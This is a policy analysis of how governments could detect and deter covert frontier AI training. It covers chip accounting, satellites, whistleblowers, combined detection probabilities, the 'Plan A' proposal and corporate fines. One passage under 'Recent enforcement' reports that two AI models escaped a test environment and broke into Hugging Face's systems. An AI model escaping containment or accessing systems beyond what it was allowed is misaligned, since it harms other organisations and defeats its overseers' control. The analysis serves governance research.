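New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and if that failed, governments could halt production.

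The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the rest and leave roughly a million chips, about 5% of the world's stock, unaccounted for. Most of these are probably doing ordinary work, but an agreement signed today would start with that much uncertainty.

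Inspectors inside a declared data centre could watch the machines on camera, measure power and network traffic, read records kept by the chips, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. If they were still unsure, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. That last step needs no new technology, but it is harder to let permitted work continue under inspection without exposing its secrets. According to an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But good inspection of declared sites may push a violator elsewhere, as it seems to have done with plutonium.

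Satellites can search elsewhere without the suspected state's permission. Analysts measure AI computing in multiples of the H100, an Nvidia chip, and a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could detect most such sites if nobody were trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They can't rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They note that the 10,000 figure comes from a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

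Electricity records could narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. This is probably an undercount, but a well-staffed inspectorate could still visit every such site in a year. Smelters and other factories also draw steady power, so high consumption justifies a visit but doesn't prove that a site is a data centre. The records also come from utilities in the country under suspicion.

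Whether inspectors need to find sites as small as 10,000 H100s depends on what the agreement forbids. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Running at a typical 40% of its top speed, a site with 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach the highest limit and three days to reach the lowest. Satellites might therefore be enough to enforce a high limit but not a low one. Enforcement would also get harder over time. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, a project that required 100,000 chips when the agreement was signed would require 10,000 about two years later.

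People working on a secret project can reveal it, however small its building is. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a UN advisory board, lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware checks. Suppose each of the two hundred researchers at the secret military site had a 0.5% chance a year of telling outsiders. The chance that at least one would do so over eighteen months is 78%. If each had a 0.1% chance a year, it would be 26%.

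The rate could be far lower in a closed state. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed secret for seventeen years, which suggests fewer than one employee in 100,000 gave outsiders convincing evidence in a given year. At that rate, two hundred people would keep an eighteen-month secret more than 99% of the time. AI researchers have more contacts abroad than Soviet weapons scientists did, and other governments could reward them for coming forward, so their rate is probably higher, though nobody has measured it.

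On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published a paper on how the US and China, the most likely parties to a treaty, might check each other's AI commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) turns broad goals into concrete claims that an outsider could check, then discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It finds that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. It is useful that researchers from both countries could agree on this, but their finding also means that a treaty signed this winter would have to rely partly on untested tools.

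### How the methods combine

Several mediocre methods can add up to a good one. If they are independent, a project escapes only if every method misses it, so the overall probability of detection is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that chip accounting had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project in time, satellites and power data 40%, intelligence 50%, whistleblowers 30%, and inspections of declared sites 20%. No single method exceeds 50%, but if they failed independently, together they would catch about 90% of projects, which matches the IAEA's highest sampling standard.

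The detection methods are unlikely to be fully independent. Satellites and power records both work best on large sites, and intelligence agencies often get information from whistleblowers. If every method misses the same 15% of projects, but each catches enough of the rest to keep its average the same, overall detection falls from 90% to 80%. The largest gain it can deter then falls from nine times the loss to four times. Adding more methods that miss the same projects could not raise detection above 85%.

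The 15% also assumes that violators choose their projects without regard to the inspectors. A government that knew of a shared weakness would choose a project to exploit it, and the probability of detection could then be close to 0. Such a project would probably be smaller or slower than the one the government would like to run, and so less valuable, which gives other states some protection. Because p varies with the kind of project, inspectors have to judge for each kind whether the chance of catching it is high enough given what it could achieve.

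False alarms combine in the same way as detections. If each of the five methods has a 3% chance of wrongly implicating an innocent state, the chance that at least one will is 14%. Governments would want two methods to agree before they acted. That would cut the chance of a false alarm to under 1%, but it would also cut detection from 90% to 60%. Even if a false alarm did as much harm as a real one, acting on a single method would deter gains of up to about 7.5 times the loss, while waiting for a second would deter gains of only up to about 1.5 times the loss. It might be better to let one alarm trigger an inspection and to impose penalties only if the inspection finds a violation.

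### Plan A's estimate

The most specific estimate for AI is part of the "Plan A" proposal. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan through a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on covert projects covers a case in which China begins secretly setting chips aside a year before the deal. It assumes that China runs this effort competently and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

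Larsen and his co-authors estimate with 80% confidence that China would end up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their scenario has a world total equivalent to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100s. Their median is about 1.5 million, and one branch of the scenario uses about 500,000.

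These amounts far exceed those at the hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten worry about. Even 500,000 H100s would draw around 500 megawatts, though chips in 2029 should do the same work with less power. A state might therefore collect that many chips without getting caught and still be unable to run them unnoticed. The figures cover only the first step, and the authors think it very likely that others would detect a project of 500,000 H100s once it was under way. They give a secret project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough.

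The argument about speed rests on the assumption that computing power is a main driver of progress. About half of the 200 million would go to AI research, so a secret project with 500,000 would have about 0.5% as much computing power as open research. The estimated chance of detection depends much more on judgement. The team describes its modelling as a best guess, says its members had different intuitions, and lists detection among the subjects most in need of further work.

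The "under 10%" figure is the chance that a project both escapes detection and then succeeds, so it does not require a detection probability of over 90%. If only one hidden project in five would progress fast enough, a 50% chance of detection would be enough to bring the figure down to 10%.

### The critics of Plan A

Critics object that publishing all AI research also helps the violator, whose researchers could read about every new method as soon as anyone discovered it. Nobody could take that knowledge back. Plan A concedes this, but argues that open development should advance mainly by adding computing power, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a hundred million chips. Regulators could also steer companies towards improvements that do not spread easily, such as large collections of training tasks or software designed around particular hardware.

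One critic doubts that a small share of the world's computing is as harmless as it sounds. On a common estimate, a human brain does about as much computing as one H100, so 1.5 million H100s would match more than a million brains. Researchers with that much computing might also rediscover methods that the agreement banned. Plan A fairly points out that the 1.5 million figure does not account for the chance of detection, but its case then depends on detection, the step it is least able to model.

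A state could also hide chips before the agreement begins, and even a perfect record of new production would not reveal them. Plan A's estimate allows for a year of preparation, but the upper end of its range is 1.4% of the world's computing, while about 5% of today's chips have no known owner. Governments would therefore have to improve their records a good deal before 2029.

Some of the tools do not exist yet. In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors and ways to check AI work without exposing it. The authors think governments would probably find a secret project with 500,000 H100s even without these tools, but they are less sure.

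Critics also argue that a state could benefit from the agreement even if its secret project never got anywhere. Suppose a country two years behind the leader signs, the leader stops, and the follower openly catches up to the permitted limit, gaining a great deal from its rival's pause. This is a serious worry for the leader, but it does not necessarily make cheating more tempting. The follower gets the same benefit by complying, and it stands to lose that benefit if others catch it cheating and the leader starts again. Cheating becomes a greater danger once the follower has caught up and has less to lose.

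*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in great detail how to make computing visible to governments but includes no procedures for reaching decisions. If so, Plan A covers detection more fully than what happens after it.

### More computing or less?

Plan A lets declared computing power keep growing so that a secret project falls further behind. If a state hides 1.5 million H100s when the world has 200 million, it holds 0.75% of the total. If the world's computing power then grows tenfold and the state cannot add to its hidden stock, its share falls to 0.075%. If governments instead destroyed half of all declared chips, its share would roughly double, to about 1.5%.

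Critics who would rather limit or dismantle computing reply that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can police ideas. A secret project would have trouble finding new chips in a world that had stopped making them. If it did build a smarter AI, it would still have to use it to produce factories, robots and drones, which would be conspicuous in a world that otherwise had few of them. Growth in the stock of chips also makes it easier to lose track of them, since 0.1% of a stock ten times as large is ten times as many chips. Forethought's worry about stored-up computing, described in the previous section, also supports the critics' view.

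Which side is right depends on whether a secret project has to beat its rivals or only reach some fixed level. If it needs better AI than everyone else, more declared computing makes it less likely to succeed. If 1.5 million H100s and the right algorithm are enough for a superintelligence that nobody can resist, declared computing offers little protection, and public research may produce the algorithm sooner. Plan A's approach seems stronger early on, while progress still takes a lot of computing, and weaker as algorithms improve.

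### Why states may not accept better detection

Even if better inspections were technically possible, governments might refuse them. Coe and Vaynman argue that checking compliance can expose military secrets, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their argument to AI. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Missile silos are easy to see from above and have no civilian use, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data centre is somewhere in between, because outsiders can see the building but not the work inside it.

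Daley thinks better technology could make this harder. Software that is good at finding forbidden training in records is also good at extracting secrets from them, now or years later. A state that fears this will hand over fewer records. The other side then becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the first state more fearful.

Daley's remedy is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep models, customer data and training data private. Daley says it is still a conjecture that this approach would work against a determined state.

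Nuclear history is more encouraging, and suggests that states can come to accept inspectors. The Soviet Union refused inspections in the missile agreements of 1972 because it feared spying, but accepted them fifteen years later, in 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker also quotes an IAEA report that there had been no substantiated leak of the confidential information the agency had handled since 1970.

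Politics can determine the detection probability, as the test ban talks of 1963 show. The United States wanted seven visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

Suppose there were fifty suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three visits would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If five were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 28% and 55%. In that case, seven visits would deter a state whose gain from cheating undetected was slightly larger than its loss from being caught, while three would deter it only if the gain was no more than about two fifths of the loss. The extra visits therefore mattered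 if a state needed several tests, but even seven offered little protection against a single test. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Opponents of a test ban also pointed out that a state could in principle muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and they assumed this would be easy. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Daley expects the same arguments over AI, where opponents of an agreement can present any imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

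Research that needs few chips may remain hard to detect however much access states give inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on limits to training computation, partly because nobody understands AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule that inspectors could check. But a model can become more capable without a new training run by using more computing power for each answer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to check limits on the research itself, and lists 28 candidate mechanisms for finding covert projects, monitoring high-risk organisations, checking declared chips and stopping dangerous knowledge from spreading. It ranks them by informally weighing costs and benefits, so the ranking gives little basis for estimating a detection probability. For now, turning a new idea into a powerful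 system takes a large cluster, which gives inspectors a second chance to notice the project, but that chance will shrink if smaller clusters become sufficient.

### The estimates beside the thresholds

The table shows the largest gain, as a multiple of the loss, that each detection probability could deter a state from pursuing. The last column uses the earlier guess for how often rivals would stop a great power's project by force. The 80%, 68% and 60% rows come from the invented example of five methods and are not forecasts.

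| Detection probability | Where it comes from | If denial is certain | If r = 90% | If r = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | IAEA's highest sampling level; five independent methods | 9 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 80% | The same methods with a shared blind spot | 4 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 68% | Independent methods with half as much time | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 60% | Two methods must agree | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | IAEA's middle sampling level | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
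| 20% | IAEA's lowest sampling level | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Gan's threshold of 32% looks attainable, since every row but the last exceeds it. That threshold applies when a caught state fears a dangerous race and its rival is sure to resume development. Deterring a leader who expects the gain to be twice the loss requires a 67% chance of detection. The methods could reach that with the blind spot, or barely with half the time, but not if governments waited for two methods to agree. If the leader suspected the rival of cheating and this raised the gain to seven times the loss, only the top row would be high enough.

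A leader who sees a 5% chance of a decisive advantage and fears sanctions like those on Russia stands to gain about 4.2 times what they would lose. If denial is certain, deterring them requires an 81% chance of detection, just above what the methods achieve with the blind spot. If r is 40%, even certain detection would not deter them.

On the earlier assumptions, a decisive advantage is worth 33 years of GDP to a leader, so a 10% chance of getting one undetected, the upper limit in Plan A, is worth 3.3 years. Even if the chance of detection were 90%, the loss from being caught would have to be almost four years of GDP to outweigh that. A war or a disastrous race could cost that much, but sanctions as severe as those on Russia would cost less than half a year. For such sanctions to be enough, the chance of escaping detection and succeeding would have to be about 1%, which is compatible with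 "under 10%" but is a much stronger claim than Plan A makes.

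## Whether companies are easier to deter than states

Companies build most of the world's leading AI models, so a government that joined a restraint agreement would have to enforce it against its own companies. This looks easier than deterring other states. Suppose a company expects to gain $20 billion (G) by secretly training a forbidden model, would lose $60 billion (L) if caught, and would then certainly have to give up the project (r = 1). The detection threshold, G/(rG + L), is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. Suppose instead that a state stands to gain 20 times what it would lose, and other states have a 90% chance of stopping its project once they find it. The threshold is then 20/(18 + 1), or about 105%, so even certain detection would not deter the state. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

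The company is easier to deter because it has more to lose than to gain. Even if the government never took the gain away, the detection probability needed to deter the company would rise only to 33%. For the state, a one-in-ten chance of keeping the gain after detection is worth twice the penalty. The contrast therefore depends on whether real companies would lose more than they gain, and on whether a real government would catch at least one violation in four.

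### What a government can do to a company

A government can search a company's offices, question its staff under oath, seize its computers and ask a court to close it. A state can do none of this to another state without that state's consent or the use of force. If developers needed a licence to train large models, a regulator could also end a company's AI business by withdrawing the licence.

Some of these powers already apply to AI. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, examine the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).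 A recall takes a product off the market, but a company running a secret project might never put its model there.

Employees can also help expose a company's wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators did more to expose them than investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American financial regulator. People were significantly more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

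California's AI law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the EU's AI Office has opened a confidential reporting channel. An engineer who reports an employer risks their career, while one who exposes a military project may go to prison. In the earlier example of two hundred researchers, each had a 0.5% chance of talking per year, which gave a 78% chance of exposure over eighteen months. If legal protection doubled the yearly chance to 1%, the chance of exposure would rise to 95%.

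### Fines compared with revenue

Legislators have set much smaller penalties in AI laws than these powers would allow. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* mentions the EU AI Act's higher ceiling of 7% or €35 million, but that ceiling applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as manipulating people in harmful ways.

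OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count. The table therefore assumes a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion. The last column shows the chance of detection needed to deter it from pursuing a $20 billion gain if the fine were its only loss and denial were certain.

| Law | Maximum fine | Fine in this example | Threshold |
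|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1.5 billion | 93% |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million | $3.5 billion | 85% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | over 99.9% |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million | over 99.9% |
| US chip export rules, civil fines | About $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction | $5 billion on a $2.5 billion sale | 80% |

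The company in the example earns $1 million in about ten minutes. Even the EU's 3% fine leaves it in much the same position as the state. If the government had a 90% chance of stopping the project after finding it, the company would expect to keep $2 billion of its gain and pay a $1.5 billion fine, so even the certainty of being caught would not deter it. As a share of income, the fine is far smaller than the sanctions on Russia, which might cost 4% of GDP every year for a decade.

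Nobody designed these laws to enforce a cap on AI, and none of them forbids training a model above a given size. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and public bodies check what they disclose. A fine for failing to publish a safety plan does not need to match the profit from a forbidden model. But legislators would face pressure to keep penalties small in a stricter law too. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it.

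### Recent enforcement

Regulators have started using their powers, mainly because of a series of break-ins by AI agents into other organisations' systems. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The same doubt would matter for a secret project, because a company might keep it in testing indefinitely.

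California opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on 15 November. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. About four months passed between OpenAI's confirmation and the lawsuit. That is fast for a court case and would fit inside a twelve-month response window, but a lawsuit does not by itself stop anyone from training a model.

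American export rules have a longer record. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, lists several recent cases. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying a Chinese military university. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty after making nearly three million chip components that ended up with Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Outside researchers found one of those components in a Huawei processor in October 2024, too late to stop TSMC from making them.

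The committee argues that weak enforcement and tight legal caps on fines let exporters treat violations as a cost of doing business. The caps seem to be the smaller problem, at least for dealers. If a dealer makes a 50% margin on a sale and faces a fine of twice the sale's value, the profit is a quarter of the fine, so a 25% chance of paying the full fine would be enough to deter the dealer, even if it always kept the profit.

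Dealers probably face a much lower chance than that. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The figure is rough because it is extrapolated from known cases. The responsible US agency had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. According to Grunewald and Fist, smugglers probably made more than twice the agency's annual enforcement budget from three reported cases.

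One recommendation is to reward people who report violations. A similar SEC programme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. A reward scheme can therefore pay for itself, though it works best when the violator has money to pay.

### How often authorities catch corporate wrongdoing

Nobody has measured how often companies break AI rules in secret. The best comparisons come from price fixing and accounting fraud, where governments have been able to use subpoenas, fines and prison sentences for decades.

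Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that American authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a price-fixing conspiracy in any given year. They based this on how long known conspiracies had lasted, using a statistical model of how conspiracies begin and end. If the chance of ending is the same every year, an average life of seven years means that about one in seven conspiracies ends each year. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied the same approach to cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969, and got 12.9% to 13.3%.

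These figures are the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, as Harrington and Wei show in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, though people often quote them as the chance of getting caught. Some cartels collapse because their members quarrel or the market changes. Suppose 15% of cartels end each year. If the authorities catch 12% a year and the other 3% collapse unnoticed, a fifth of all cartels escape. If the authorities catch only 5% and the other 10% collapse unnoticed, two thirds escape. The average life of the known cartels would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show how many the authorities never find.

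Even taken at face value, the cartel figures are too low to deter the company in the opening example. A yearly detection chance of 13% to 17% becomes 19% to 24% over an eighteen-month project, just short of the 25% threshold. At a 20% chance, deterring the company would require a loss of four times the gain, or $80 billion, even if denial were certain. That is more than a year's revenue for the developer in the table.

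The estimated detection rate for corporate fraud is somewhat higher. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) bases its estimate on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had audited about a fifth of large American companies. After the scandal at Enron, an Andersen client, in late 2001, new auditors, journalists and investors examined Andersen's other clients much more closely than usual. For example, if both groups were equally likely to have committed fraud, and existing frauds then came to light at 6% of those clients but only 2% of other companies, ordinary scrutiny would be detecting at most a third of frauds.

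Those percentages are invented, but a third is also the study's best estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 45%, and different definitions of misconduct give figures from 29% to 52%. All are upper limits, because the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds too. The method assumes that, before the collapse, Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. The study compares the two groups and cites earlier research that found no difference.

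A detection rate of 33% would deter the company in the opening example, while one of 24% would narrowly fail. A $60 billion loss might come from a fall in the company's share price. The same study uses an earlier estimate that companies lose about 25% of their share value when a fraud comes to light, which would be $60 billion for a company worth $240 billion. Shares might fall much less if a company were caught with a forbidden model, unless investors expected the government to close it. Investors learn from a fraud that the company's profits were false, but they would learn from a forbidden model that the company's technology was better than they had thought, as well as that it had broken the law.

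A large AI project should be easier to find than a cartel, which needs only a few managers who keep quiet. Training takes chips and electricity, and a regulator could keep inspectors in every large data centre. But cartels have customers who may notice suspicious prices, and members who may confess in return for leniency. A company training a model by itself has neither, so regulators may depend on the company to tell them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post".

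### Companies with little to lose

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested, but creditors and regulators cannot pursue their other property. A start-up worth $5 billion can therefore lose at most $5 billion, however large the fine in the statute. If it could gain $20 billion by cheating, the detection probability needed to deter it would be 80%, even if getting caught always denied it that gain. If it were close to bankruptcy and worth only $500 million, the probability needed would rise to 98%, because its owners would get nearly all the benefit if the gamble succeeded and bear very little of the loss if it failed.

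A restraint agreement could leave companies with little to lose. Investors value AI developers largely for the models they expect them to build, and a pause would delay those models or rule them out. Suppose a developer is worth $60 billion before the pause and $15 billion after it, and could still gain $20 billion by cheating. Because it can now lose at most $15 billion, the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 25% to 57%. Developers would be easier to deter under a slowdown that left them with a profitable business.

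Chip smugglers have already used companies that are worth almost nothing. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes one group that allegedly exported restricted chips through a property company in Florida, and another in Singapore that named a shell company as the buyer. Closing such a company costs its owners very little. To hold the people in charge responsible, the committee wants chief executives to personally certify high-risk export applications and to face criminal charges if they knowingly or recklessly certify something false.

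### A company that expects decisive power

The $20 billion gain assumes that the company wants profit. Its leaders might believe that the forbidden model could give them a decisive advantage over competitors, and perhaps over governments. Suppose a company worth $60 billion sees a 2% chance of gaining power that its leaders value at $60 trillion. The expected gain is $1.2 trillion, which is 20 times the most the company can lose, the same ratio as for the state in the opening example. Deterrence then needs a 95% chance of detection if denial is certain, and is impossible if denial fails one time in ten.

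The company would still be easier to stop than a state, because it needs electricity, chips and staff from a country whose police can cut the power and arrest its managers. If the government acts before anyone copies the trained model abroad or uses it to resist, a denial chance of more than 95% is quite plausible against a company, though not against a nuclear-armed state.

The company might also be unable to keep its advantage, because a government that discovered such a powerful model on its territory would be strongly tempted to take it. If the company's leaders thought there was a 90% chance of this, their expected gain would fall to $120 billion, or twice the loss, and the threshold would fall to 67%. The risk of seizure makes the company more cautious but does little to reassure other countries, because they would then face a government that had acquired a decisive advantage, whether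 or not it had planned to.

### When the government shields or directs the company

All the company examples so far assume that the government wants to enforce the law. Suppose regulators have a 40% chance of discovering the $20 billion project in time, which is above the 25% threshold. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that ministers would drop the case to protect a national champion, it sees only a 20% chance of being caught and punished, so it will cheat.

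Foreign regulators can sometimes punish a company that its home government prefers to leave alone. The EU can do this to American companies because it calculates its fines on worldwide turnover. But the home government can retaliate. When the EU fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, President Trump threatened a trade investigation.

Foreign authorities have even less power over a company whose computers are in its home country. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and a US–China agreement limit American export investigations inside China. According to a congressional letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, visits to check on chipmaking equipment need Chinese permission, can take months to arrange, and are escorted. In February 2026, a senior American official said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek possessed banned Nvidia chips,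 probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that might reveal them. American officials could threaten the suppliers, but they could not search the data centre.

A government can also order a company to cheat. The committee notes that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state, including in intelligence work, and the American government could start a secret project through a classified contract. The company would then have little to fear from domestic law and might lose more by refusing than by complying. Its government could pay its costs, protect it from prosecution and forbid its employees to talk. Deterrence would then depend on what the state stands to gain and lose, so the threshold would no longer be 25% but whatever it takes to deter the state.

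Strict company law alone therefore gives a rival government little assurance, because the law might not be applied to a project the other government wanted. Enforcement that is independent of the national government helps somewhat. California sued OpenAI without needing federal approval, and a president who wanted to use an American company for a secret project would have to keep state prosecutors, judges and journalists from exposing it. The federal government could try to do this by invoking state secrets in court. A Chinese company has no comparable independent authority to fear once the national leadership has approved its project.
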